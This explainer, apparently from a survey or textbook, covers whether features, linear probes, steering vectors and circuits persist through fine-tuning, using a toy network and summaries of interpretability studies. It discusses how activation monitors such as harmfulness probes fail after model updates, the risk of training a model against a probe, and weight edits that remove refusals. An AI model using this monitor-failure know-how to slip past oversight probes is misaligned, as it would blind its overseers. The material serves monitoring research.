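Fine-tuning can also leave a feature almost unchanged and add circuits that read it slightly differently. Suppose the small network's old readout still uses the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and obtains c, while a new circuit uses (1, 0.2, 0, 0) and obtains c + 0.2n. These directions are about 11 degrees apart, and the two readings correlate at 0.98. We could call this one feature with two readouts or two nearly parallel features.

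The case for counting two features is that the circuits compute different things. If the new circuit responds only when its reading exceeds 1, it responds when c and n are both +1 but not when c is +1 and n is −1. Labelling both readings "c" would hide that the new circuit depends on n. The case for counting one feature is that we should expect directions to tilt slightly whenever a model trains further, for example to reduce interference from other features. If every tilt counted as a new feature, hardly any feature would survive fine-tuning.

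The network's computation depends on the size of the difference between the two directions and on how the circuits respond to it, whether or not we have a name for that difference. Some would still say that only a tilt towards a recognisable property, such as n, creates a new concept. It seems better to report the two directions and the angle between them, and to call them one feature only within a stated tolerance.

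An SAE can't settle the question by itself because it learns from activations, and the activation here is (c, n, 0, 0) whether one circuit reads it or two. The dictionary is therefore the same in both cases. The circuits differ in the later weights, and we can detect this by changing n while holding c fixed, which leaves the old reading the same and changes the new one by 0.4.

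## Do probes and steering vectors made before fine-tuning still work?

Developers and auditors use simple tools that depend on particular directions in a model's activations. A probe detects a property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that we add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A probe or steering vector made for the base model still uses the old direction when we apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model, even if fine-tuning has moved the representation.

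### Frozen and refitted probes

A refitted probe shows whether the information is still there, while a frozen probe can fail just because the information has moved.

Suppose fine-tuning rotates the plane of neurons 1 and 2 in the small network by an angle θ, so that neuron 1 changes from c to c cos θ − n sin θ. The frozen probe still outputs the sign of neuron 1. The table also gives the probe's AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a random input with c = +1 scores higher than a random input with c = −1, counting ties as half.

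| Rotation | Neuron 1 when c = +1 | Neuron 1 when c = −1 | Frozen accuracy | Frozen AUC | Refitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.37 or 1.37 | −0.37 or −1.37 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 45° | 0 or 1.41 | 0 or −1.41 | 75% (ties split) | 0.875 | 100% |
| 60° | −0.37 or 1.37 | 0.37 or −1.37 | 50% | 0.75 | 100% |

The 30-degree rotation does no harm because the two classes were already far enough apart. At 60 degrees, the sign of neuron 1 depends only on n.

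A frozen probe can also fail without rotation. If fine-tuning adds 2 to neuron 1, its value is 3 when c = +1 and 1 when c = −1. The probe still ranks the inputs perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but a threshold at zero now assigns every input to c = +1 and is right half the time. Moving the threshold to 2 fixes this probe, whereas the probe at 60 degrees needs a new direction.

### A harmfulness probe on eight successors

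In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One successor was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1. The other was the chat model that the base model's developer released.

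The training prompts came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words, such as the safe "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe "How can I kill a person?" Each probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups of related types and tested each group with a probe trained on the other seven. A second test used 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones, all from OR-Bench, which was not used in training.

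Tsatsos also measured how far the *safety direction*, which points from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones, had rotated in each successor.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | XSTest AUC on base | Change on successor | OR-Bench AUC on base | Change on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.747 | −0.010 |
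| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | −0.006 | 0.747 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.669 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | +0.017 | 0.669 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.702 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | +0.027 | 0.702 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.840 | −0.015 |
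| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | +0.006 | 0.840 | +0.011 |

No frozen probe's AUC fell by more than 0.015 on either test, and the size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos describes the observed accuracies as similar but does not claim to have shown that they are equal. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval on XSTest includes losses of up to 0.045. All the XSTest intervals are too narrow because any two of the eight probes share most of their training prompts.

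Losses on some topics can also be much larger than the average. When Tsatsos fixed the layer in advance, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.019 on average after distillation, but 0.125 on prompts about historical events.

The probes' thresholds were less stable than their rankings. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones, but their AUCs on the same benchmark changed by at most 0.042. As in the small network when we added 2 to neuron 1, an old threshold can fail even when the AUC is stable.

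#### Is the rotation specific to safety?

To check whether the safety direction had rotated unusually far, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts, using labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from the possible ways to split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three were based on whether a prompt started with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first word, or was longer than the median.

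Distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than the directions for any of the 35 splits in three families, and slightly less than any of them in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It rotated the prompt-length direction further than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30 to 35 degrees therefore seems typical of distillation in these models and is not evidence that distillation targeted safety.

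#### What the probes detect

A stable AUC is less useful if the probe only detects alarming words, because a text classifier could do that without access to the model. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, based on short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, which the base models' probes beat by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. So part of what survived fine-tuning was probably a representation of how harmful a prompt sounds.

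Tsatsos lists other limitations. All the base models are from the Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1 families, and all the distilled models come from one recipe. The chat models processed raw prompts without their chat template. The labels mark what a model should refuse, but the study did not measure what the models did or test whether they used the safety direction.

The study also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, models fine-tuned only with reinforcement learning had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's, so the run barely tested whether probes still work after activations change.

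### How much separation should a rotated probe keep?

Under simple assumptions, we can calculate how much a rotation should weaken a probe. Suppose the successor's activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two Gaussian clouds, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance D apart. The best probe projects activations onto the line between the centres. Its average scores for the two classes differ by D, and the scores within each class have standard deviation σ, so the class separation is d′ = D/σ.

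A frozen probe reads along a direction at an angle θ to that line. The distance between the centres along its direction is D cos θ. The spread is still σ because the clouds are round, so the separation is

D cos θ / σ = d′ cos θ.

If fine-tuning rotates a feature's direction by an angle θ, a probe frozen before fine-tuning keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation available in the fine-tuned model. For a 30-degree rotation, that is 87%.

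To compare this prediction with measured AUCs, we need to convert them into separations. If we draw one score at random from each class, the difference between the two has a mean of d′σ and a standard deviation of √2σ. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2) and d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Tsatsos divided the frozen probe's d′ by that of a probe trained on the successor itself. The results for the distilled models on XSTest are below. The predicted AUCs come from applying the formula to the average AUCs of the successors' own probes.

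| Base model | Successor's own probe, AUC | Predicted frozen AUC | Measured frozen AUC | Predicted share (cos θ) | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.881 | 0.83 | 0.875 | 82% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.930 | 0.89 | 0.897 | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.923 | 0.89 | 0.903 | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.958 | 0.93 | 0.942 | 86% | 95% |

Even the predicted losses look small when measured by AUC, because large changes in separation have little effect on an AUC already above 0.9. For Qwen2.5-32B, the predicted AUC is about the same as the probe's original 0.931. The distilled model separates the two classes more clearly than the base model, which would offset the entire loss from the rotation. An unchanged AUC therefore doesn't show that the rotation caused no loss.

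The frozen probes kept 6 to 16 percentage points more than cos θ predicted in all four families. This evidence is weak, because only the difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and among the chat models the probes kept more than predicted in two families and less in the other two. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory and suggests that part of the rotation may lie in directions that the probe doesn't read.

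### Directions that no probe reads

Lee and Kondor, whose theorem relates the final layers of models with equal outputs, also describe exactly which changes a set of linear probes can't detect. If we stack the probes' weight vectors as the rows of a matrix W, their scores on an activation h are Wh. Adding a vector u to h changes the scores by Wu. The vectors with Wu = 0 form the *probe-invisible subspace*. The *probe-visible quotient* is the activation space with any two activations treated as the same if they differ by a vector in that subspace.

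For example, suppose neuron 3 of the small network carries a third property m, so the activation is (c, n, m, 0). One probe has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and reads c, and another has weights (1, 1, 0, 0) and reads c + n. The invisible subspace consists of neurons 3 and 4, and the quotient records only neurons 1 and 2. If fine-tuning changes the activation to (c, n, 0, c), it erases m and adds a second copy of c, but both probes give the same scores as before. A third probe with weights (2, 1, 0, 0) wouldn't detect the change either, because its score is the sum of the other two.

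Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes of two models can produce the same set of scoring functions on the same inputs, an invertible linear map relates the two quotients. The parts of the models that are invisible to the probes can differ completely. For a monitor to keep working after fine-tuning, only the quotient has to persist.

The example also shows that a direction can rotate without affecting a frozen probe. Fine-tuning changed the difference between the average activations for c = +1 and c = −1 from (2, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 0, 2), a rotation of 45 degrees, but the first probe still detects c as well as before.

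However, an invisible rotation doesn't by itself explain why a probe would keep a larger share than cos θ. Suppose neurons 1 and 4 also contain independent noise of equal size. The old probe separates the classes as well as before, but a new probe can combine both copies of c, so the old one gets only cos 45°, or 71%, of the separation now available. If the noise in neuron 4 is twice as large, the second copy is less useful and the old probe gets 89%. The old probes could therefore have kept more than cos θ in the distilled models because the safety direction turned towards directions with more variation within each class.

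The same reasoning limits what a set of successful probes can show about the rest of the representation. Lee and Kondor tested this by moving probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to a smaller Qwen model and to Mistral-7B, neither of which is a fine-tuned version of it. They aligned only the directions used by a set of eight probes, for toxicity, sentiment and six kinds of harm. A probe for privacy violations, which was outside the set and had only 1.4% of its direction within the set's span, reached an AUC of 0.68 in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.95 when they aligned the full activations. By analogy, even if eight frozen probes still work after fine-tuning, a ninth property may have moved or disappeared along directions that none of them uses.

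### Probes that fail after smaller updates

Frozen probes failed much more often in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained linear probes at six layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then either quantized the models (stored their weights at lower precision) or trained low-rank adapters of rank 16. Only 1.9% of the probes lost at least 0.05 AUC after quantization, compared with 43% after adapter training and 54% after adapter training on a quantized model. AUC fell below 0.70 in about 14% of the fine-tuning cases.

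The results depended strongly on the property. These figures combine quantization and fine-tuning:

| Property | Share of probes losing at least 0.05 | Median change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the prompt | 57% | −0.089 |
| Harmful prompt | 36% | −0.024 |
| High-stakes situation | 21% | −0.014 |
| Safe or unsafe prompt in XSTest | 8% | −0.005 |

Duan's most stable probe used XSTest, the dataset Tsatsos trained on, so the two studies disagree less than their overall results suggest. But a probe for harmful prompts from a different dataset failed fairly often, so other harmfulness probes may not be as stable as the one on XSTest. The studies also differ in method, since Tsatsos chose a good layer for each probe and averaged over eight tokens, while Duan included all six layers and read only the last token.

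More fine-tuning doesn't necessarily do more damage to a probe. Small adapters disrupted many of Duan's privacy probes, while distillation on 800,000 samples left Tsatsos's probes almost as accurate as before. Duan suggests the privacy probes may have been fragile because they depend on fine details of the text, which the model may represent along directions with little variance. Some of the adapters were also trained to change how the models handle personal information.

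In most cases, fine-tuning had moved the information without removing it. Duan refitted 42 of the probes, and the median one recovered 98% of the lost AUC. If developers train a model against a frozen probe, the probe can also stop flagging while the classes remain separable. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines this risk.

#### Repairing a probe without new labels

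A probe whose direction has moved may not need new labelled examples. Duan ran the base model and its successor on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a map from the successor's activations to the base model's, and then applied the frozen probe to the mapped activations. In the small network, this would mean rotating the plane back by 60 degrees before checking the sign of neuron 1.

This method repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering at least half of the lost AUC. Many recovered much more. The privacy probes' AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 from 0.855, and the mapping brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861. Fitting the map on mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models input by input.

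Another approach makes the probe insensitive to rotation from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) replaces each activation with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of *anchor* inputs. Rotating the whole space doesn't change these angles. In the small network, we could use the two inputs with c = +1 as anchors. An activation's angles to the two anchors then add up to 90 degrees when c = +1 and 270 degrees when c = −1. These sums stay the same in the turned and moved successors, where a frozen probe on neuron 1 fails. The anchored probe needs only geometric persistence, but we have to run the anchors through each successor.

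Bakker and Louizos found that anchored probes lost less performance than ordinary probes after model updates. In most of their tests, they moved probes between separately trained models, and the anchored probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUC on average. The results varied by task. When the probes predicted correct answers, the average AUC fell from 96.2% to 95.9% on one set of exam questions and from 89.1% to 72.5% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

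A learned map between separate models can also fail for some properties. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), probes moved from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on the code and language datasets. Retraining the probes on the same features fixed this.

### Steering vectors after fine-tuning

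For a steering vector to keep working after fine-tuning, it must still point in the right direction, and the later layers must respond to it as before. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, adding one vector at each layer and leaving the model's own weights fixed. They then inserted the vectors into related models. In the table, 1 means that the transferred vectors improved the recipient as much as vectors trained on it directly, and 0 means no improvement. The maths models are versions of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematical text.

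| Transfer | Relation | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | Base model to successor | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base to maths | Base model to successor | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct to base | Successor to base model | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Maths to base | Successor to base model | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Instruct to maths | Between two successors | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
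| Maths to instruct | Between two successors | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Vectors from the base models kept at least half of their effect in the instruct models, but only about a third in the maths models. In all three families, transfer from base to instruct worked better than the reverse. Du and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they moved activations for true and false statements between base and post-trained models. The asymmetry was reversed for the 7B maths model, whose vectors worked better in the base model than the base model's vectors did in it.

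Part of these gains could come from wording patterns that the related models share, rather than from a complex representation of reasoning that survived fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found that it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt produced about three quarters of that vector's gain. The transferred vectors act at every layer and probably do more than this.

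A developer can also write a steering effect permanently into the weights. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, did this in five instruction-tuned models to remove refusals or shorten answers, then fine-tuned the models further. The edit that removed refusals lost 69% of its effect on average after supervised fine-tuning but only 2% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit itself on average. The original behaviour came back mostly through other changes to the weights, so checking that an edit is still in place doesn't show that it still works.

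### Why a direction can detect a concept without changing it

Even within a single model, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose the small network's activation is again (c + 5n, n, 0, 0). A probe with weights (1, −5, 0, 0) reads c exactly. But raising c by 1 while leaving n alone changes the activation by (1, 0, 0, 0), so that is the right steering vector. Adding the probe's weights to the activation instead raises c by 26 and lowers n by 5.

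In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They compared directions ranging from the difference between two class averages to a version that corrects for variation within each class, as the probe (1, −5, 0, 0) does. To make the comparison fair, they scaled the steering vectors so that all had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text.

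The corrected directions detected truthfulness and sentiment best, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the simple difference. The directions that steered best were closer to the simple difference. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21% to 64% of the simple difference's steering effect, while the best probe for sentiment steered about as well as the simple difference.

Sadeghi and Becker also moved probes and steering vectors between the three models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probe, while the steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of its own steering vector. The probes did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but AUC exaggerates this advantage because it compresses differences near 1. With class separation as the measure, the probes did better in nine of the 12. By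 criteria the researchers had set in advance, nine comparisons were inconclusive. None of the three models is a fine-tuned version of another, so these percentages don't measure how much a steering vector loses through fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can affect probing and steering differently because they depend on different weights. A probe's accuracy depends on the activations, which the earlier layers produce. The effect of adding a steering vector v also depends on how the later layers process the activations. If r is the readout, adding v changes the output by r · v. Fine-tuning can make this number smaller even if the activations along v stay the same.

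In the stretched successor of the small network, the activation is (3c, n, 0, 0) and the readout is (1/3, 0, 0, 0). The sign of neuron 1 still detects c perfectly, but adding 1 to neuron 1 now changes the output by only a third as much as before. Tripling the steering vector restores its effect.

If fine-tuning creates a second copy of c, rescaling the steering vector may have side effects. Suppose the activation becomes (c, n, c, 0) and the readout becomes (0.2, 0, 0.8, 0). The output is still c, and a frozen probe on neuron 1 is still right on every input. But adding 1 to neuron 1 now changes the output by only 0.2. A vector five times as long would restore the effect on this output, but it would also have five times the effect on anything else that reads neuron 1. If the readout were (0, 0, 1, 0), changing neuron 1 would not affect the output at all, although the probe would still be right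 on every input.

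## Does the fine-tuned network still use the representation?

The last section ended with a version of the small network whose activation is (c, n, c, 0) and whose readout is (0, 0, 1, 0). Neuron 1 still carries c, but the output now depends only on neuron 3. We call this network the *copied* successor.

A probe on neuron 1 can't show whether the fine-tuned network still uses the representation, because it only measures activations. To find that out, we have to change the representation and see what happens to the output.

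### Removing or swapping a value

*Ablation* removes part of an activation. We can set a neuron to zero, set it to its average over many inputs, or subtract the activation's component along some direction. If this harms the network's performance more than removing a random part of the same size, the network was using what we removed. By this test, a representation persists if the same removal harms performance by a similar amount before and after fine-tuning. Setting neuron 1 to zero makes every output of the small network zero, but it has no effect on the copied successor.

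Ablation can miss a representation that has a spare copy. If the copied successor had the readout (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), removing neuron 1 would halve the output without changing its sign, so the network would still classify every input correctly. Ablation also doesn't identify what information the removed part supplied. When Wilam removed a construct's carriers, the rise in loss showed only that the model relied on those neurons.

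An *interchange intervention* tests a more specific prediction. To test whether neuron 1 carries c:

1. Run the network on a source input and record neuron 1.
2. Run it on a receiving input with a different value of c, and replace neuron 1 with the recorded value.
3. Check whether the output is what the network should produce if c had the source's value and nothing else had changed.

The share of input pairs that pass is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Suppose c and n are both −1 in the source and both +1 in the receiving input. In the base network, copying neuron 1's value from the source changes the output from +1 to −1, while copying neuron 2's changes nothing. In the copied successor, copying neuron 1's value changes nothing, while copying neuron 3's changes the output to −1, so the network still uses c but reads it from neuron 3 instead of neuron 1.

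We can also swap a whole subspace. If the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, the new activation is

h_new = h_receiving + PPᵀ(h_source − h_receiving).

### Searching for the subspace that the network uses

In the turned successor, no single neuron carries c. If the two inputs differ only in c, copying neuron 1 moves the output only halfway, from +1 to 0. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a better direction. It rotates the activation with a matrix Q, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back:

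h_new = Q⁻¹((I − D)Q h_receiving + D Q h_source).

D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates we swap and zeros for the rest. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts Q until the outputs match the predictions. We then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs. In the turned successor, DAS can find the direction (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2, which carries only c.

After fine-tuning, we can apply the base model's Q unchanged or train a new one, as with a probe. If the old Q still works, the successor uses c in the same subspace. If only a new Q works, the successor uses c in a different subspace of the same layer.

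### Moving activations between models

*Cross-model patching* runs two models on the same input and copies an activation from one into the other. If the receiving model performs as well as before, or improves to the other model's level, its later layers can use the other model's activations without translation.

The result can depend on the direction of the transfer. Putting the base network's activation (c, n, 0, 0) into the copied successor gives an output of 0, because neuron 3 is 0. Putting the successor's activation (c, n, c, 0) into the base network gives the correct output. Du and colleagues also found an asymmetry in real models, but there transfers from base to successor worked better.

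*Model stitching* puts a trained map T between the early layers of one model and the later layers of another. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) calls the two parts the source and the receiver. Both stay frozen while we train T, either to reproduce the receiver's usual activations or to make the stitched network perform the task. The score is the stitched network's performance relative to the receiver's own. If T leaves the activations unchanged, stitching is the same as cross-model patching.

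A powerful stitching map T could solve the task by itself. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* therefore requires T to be flexible enough to translate between the representations without giving the stitched network more capacity than its two parts had together. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network as a baseline, to measure how much T learns without a trained source.

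Stitching can also succeed when the source doesn't use the information. The disconnected successor has the activation (c, n, 0, 0), but all its readout weights are zero. If we stitch it to the base network's readout, the output is c for every input. Grant points out more generally that a stitching map can use directions that don't affect the source model's own behaviour.

Grant's method, *Model Alignment Search* (MAS), combines stitching with DAS. It learns a rotation and a scale factor for each model so that the same rotated coordinates carry c in both. It then swaps those coordinates between inputs, both within each model and between the models in each direction. Every kind of swap must produce the predicted output. The disconnected successor fails this test because no swap can change its output. Grant also applied MAS to versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B fine-tuned to be toxic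 or non-toxic, and reports that it could reveal the toxicity.

The following table applies each test to the copied successor.

| Test | Result that counts as persistence | Copied successor |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate neuron 1 | Same damage as in the base model | No damage |
| Swap neuron 1 | Output takes the source's value of c | Output doesn't change |
| DAS with a new rotation | Swapping some subspace has this effect | Passes, at neuron 3 |
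| Patch in the base model's activation | Output is still c | Output is 0 |
| Stitch from the base model with a fitted rotation | Output is c | Passes |
| MAS | Matching subspaces work within and between both models | Passes |

The first two tests and cross-model patching check whether the network uses c in its old location. The others allow it to move.

### One circuit in three fine-tuned models

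*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of this question in language models. It examines *entity tracking*, the ability to remember which object goes with which container. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", so the correct next word is "apple".

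"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Vicuna-7B was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat-7B was trained on arithmetic through a low-rank adapter, and FLoat-7B was trained on the same data with all its weights trainable. Both arithmetic models became much better at entity tracking, although their training data contained no such task.

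#### The same components

A *circuit* is a small set of components that carries out a task. To find one in Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues replaced the signal between pairs of components with its value from a scrambled prompt, and kept the paths whose replacement most reduced the probability of the correct answer. They started with the attention heads that affect the output directly and worked backwards. This gave 90 heads, and they removed those that contributed less than 1%, leaving 72.

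They then replaced the output of each of the other attention heads with its average and left all the feed-forward blocks in place. *Faithfulness* is the accuracy of this reduced model divided by that of the full model.

| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads from Llama-7B | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
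| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14, and random sets of 72 heads gave almost 0. So the heads that mattered in the base model were still enough for most of the performance in all three fine-tuned models.

Goat-7B gained 0.16 over Llama-7B, but the 72 heads alone gained only 0.07, less than half as much. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B directly, they found 175 heads in each, so nearly all of the original 72 had survived fine-tuning and more than a hundred others had joined them.

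#### The same function

The same heads could survive fine-tuning but start doing something else. To test this, Prakash and colleagues first identified what information the heads in Llama-7B carry by patching them from a source prompt into a receiving prompt. Suppose the source prompt asks about its third box, and the receiving prompt has different objects and labels and asks about its first box. If the patched heads carry the object, the model should answer with the source prompt's object. If they carry the object's position, the model should answer with the third object in the receiving prompt. Another kind of prompt pair tested whether the heads carry the box's label.

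The heads work mainly with position. One group gathers information about the structure of the list, and a second determines the position of the correct object. A third passes this position to the end of the prompt, where a fourth uses it to retrieve the object. The first group's role is less certain because the researchers inferred it from where those heads attend, not from the patching results.

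Repeating the interventions in the fine-tuned models showed that each of the other three groups had the same role as before. The heads that retrieve the object had become better at doing so, by up to 20% in Goat-7B. These results support persistence of function, which faithfulness alone can't establish.

#### The same format

Prakash and colleagues also introduced cross-model patching to find the source of the improvement. They copied the outputs of particular groups of heads from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B while both models processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that retrieve the object raised Llama-7B's performance to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the object's position also improved performance substantially.

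The second result is probably the better evidence for a shared format. The heads that retrieve the object write directly towards the output, so copying them may transfer a nearly finished answer. But a transmitted position helps only if Llama-7B's own retrieval heads can use it, and they evidently could.

Full fine-tuning and a low-rank adapter led to much the same result here, but the study covers one task and three fine-tuned versions of one model. Prakash and colleagues say that finding out whether such stability is typical would require testing more tasks and models.

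### Refusal circuits and the training method

Refusal of harmful requests seems to depend much more on how developers train the model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning; supervised fine-tuning that also taught the model to write out its reasoning before deciding whether a request was safe; and ORPO, which, like DPO, learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

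A refusal direction was computed in each model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Supervised fine-tuning, ORPO and training with reasoning all moved it away from the base model's direction, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. In every model family, the directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

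Activations were patched between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affect refusal. Components with a positive effect in the table promote refusal, and those with a negative effect suppress it.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | An attention head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | Feed-forward block 31 dominates (+0.90) | Effect spread over feed-forward blocks |
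| Gemma-2-9B | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven, with block 39 strongest (−0.44) | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Top feed-forward blocks promote refusal | Block 31 suppresses refusal (−0.36) | Block 32 strongest (+0.48) |

Some of these differences are uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rankings of Gemma's components correlated at only 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. That's not surprising for components with similar effects, but it means that which one ranked first isn't very informative. Qwen's rankings were much more stable, at 0.79 to 0.90. The classification of borderline prompts also varied, with 18 of 256 harmless prompts changing from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

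ORPO also used different data because it needs pairs of responses. It was trained on 11,179 prompts, while the two supervised methods used 20,000. The comparison between the supervised methods is therefore cleaner, and it shows a difference in all three families. But Nguyen and colleagues used the same random seed for their runs, so we can't tell how much two circuits would differ if only the training seed changed.

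These results are compatible with the entity-tracking study. Llama-7B could already track entities, and its fine-tuned versions inherited a working circuit. The base models in the refusal study complied with 51% to 59% of one set of adversarial harmful requests, so fine-tuning had to build much of the behaviour. The studies also used different tests. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the base model's components were still sufficient after fine-tuning, while Nguyen and colleagues looked for the strongest components in each fine-tuned model separately. Two models could have different strongest components even if the same larger set were sufficient in both. To test that, we would have to keep only the components found in one fine-tuned model and see whether the other models can still refuse with them.

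Fine-tuning may also have preserved the concept of harm while changing how that concept leads to a refusal. In eight of the nine fine-tuned models, patching the first layer already promoted refusal. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned about harmfulness during pretraining.

A behaviour learned in fine-tuning can depend heavily on components formed in pretraining. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained small models to copy either the first or the last part of a sequence, then fine-tuned them to refuse one of the two tasks. Two kinds of pretraining produced different copying circuits. In each case, patching showed that refusal relied on the components that had mattered most after pretraining, rather than on a change confined to the readout. When the two copying tasks shared components, the model also tended to refuse the task it should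 still have performed.

An inherited signal can also remain at its site while later layers use it differently. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) found this in a fine-tuned security classifier.

### Effects that the intervention creates

DAS searches for a subspace that changes the output, and it may find one that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a small linear network, much like the copied successor, to explain how this can happen.

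Suppose the copied successor's readout is (0, 0, 1, 2). The output is still c because neuron 4 is always zero in normal operation. Now consider a swap along the direction (1, 0, 0, 1)/√2 from a source input with c = −1 into an input with c = +1. Neurons 1 and 4 both fall by 1, so the activation changes from (1, n, 1, 0) to (0, n, 1, −1) and the output from 1 to −1. The output matches the source's c for every pair of inputs, so this direction has perfect interchange accuracy. But the swap achieves this by using the variation in neuron 1, which has no connection to the output, to activate the dormant neuron 4.

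Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. The model completes the sentence with Mary, the name that occurred only once. It represents which of the two names came first, and the researchers used DAS to find a direction for this. Their score is the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original preference, so at 100% the preference is gone.

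| What they swapped | In a feed-forward block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 141% |
| DAS direction, without the part that the weights reading it ignore | 14% | 128% |

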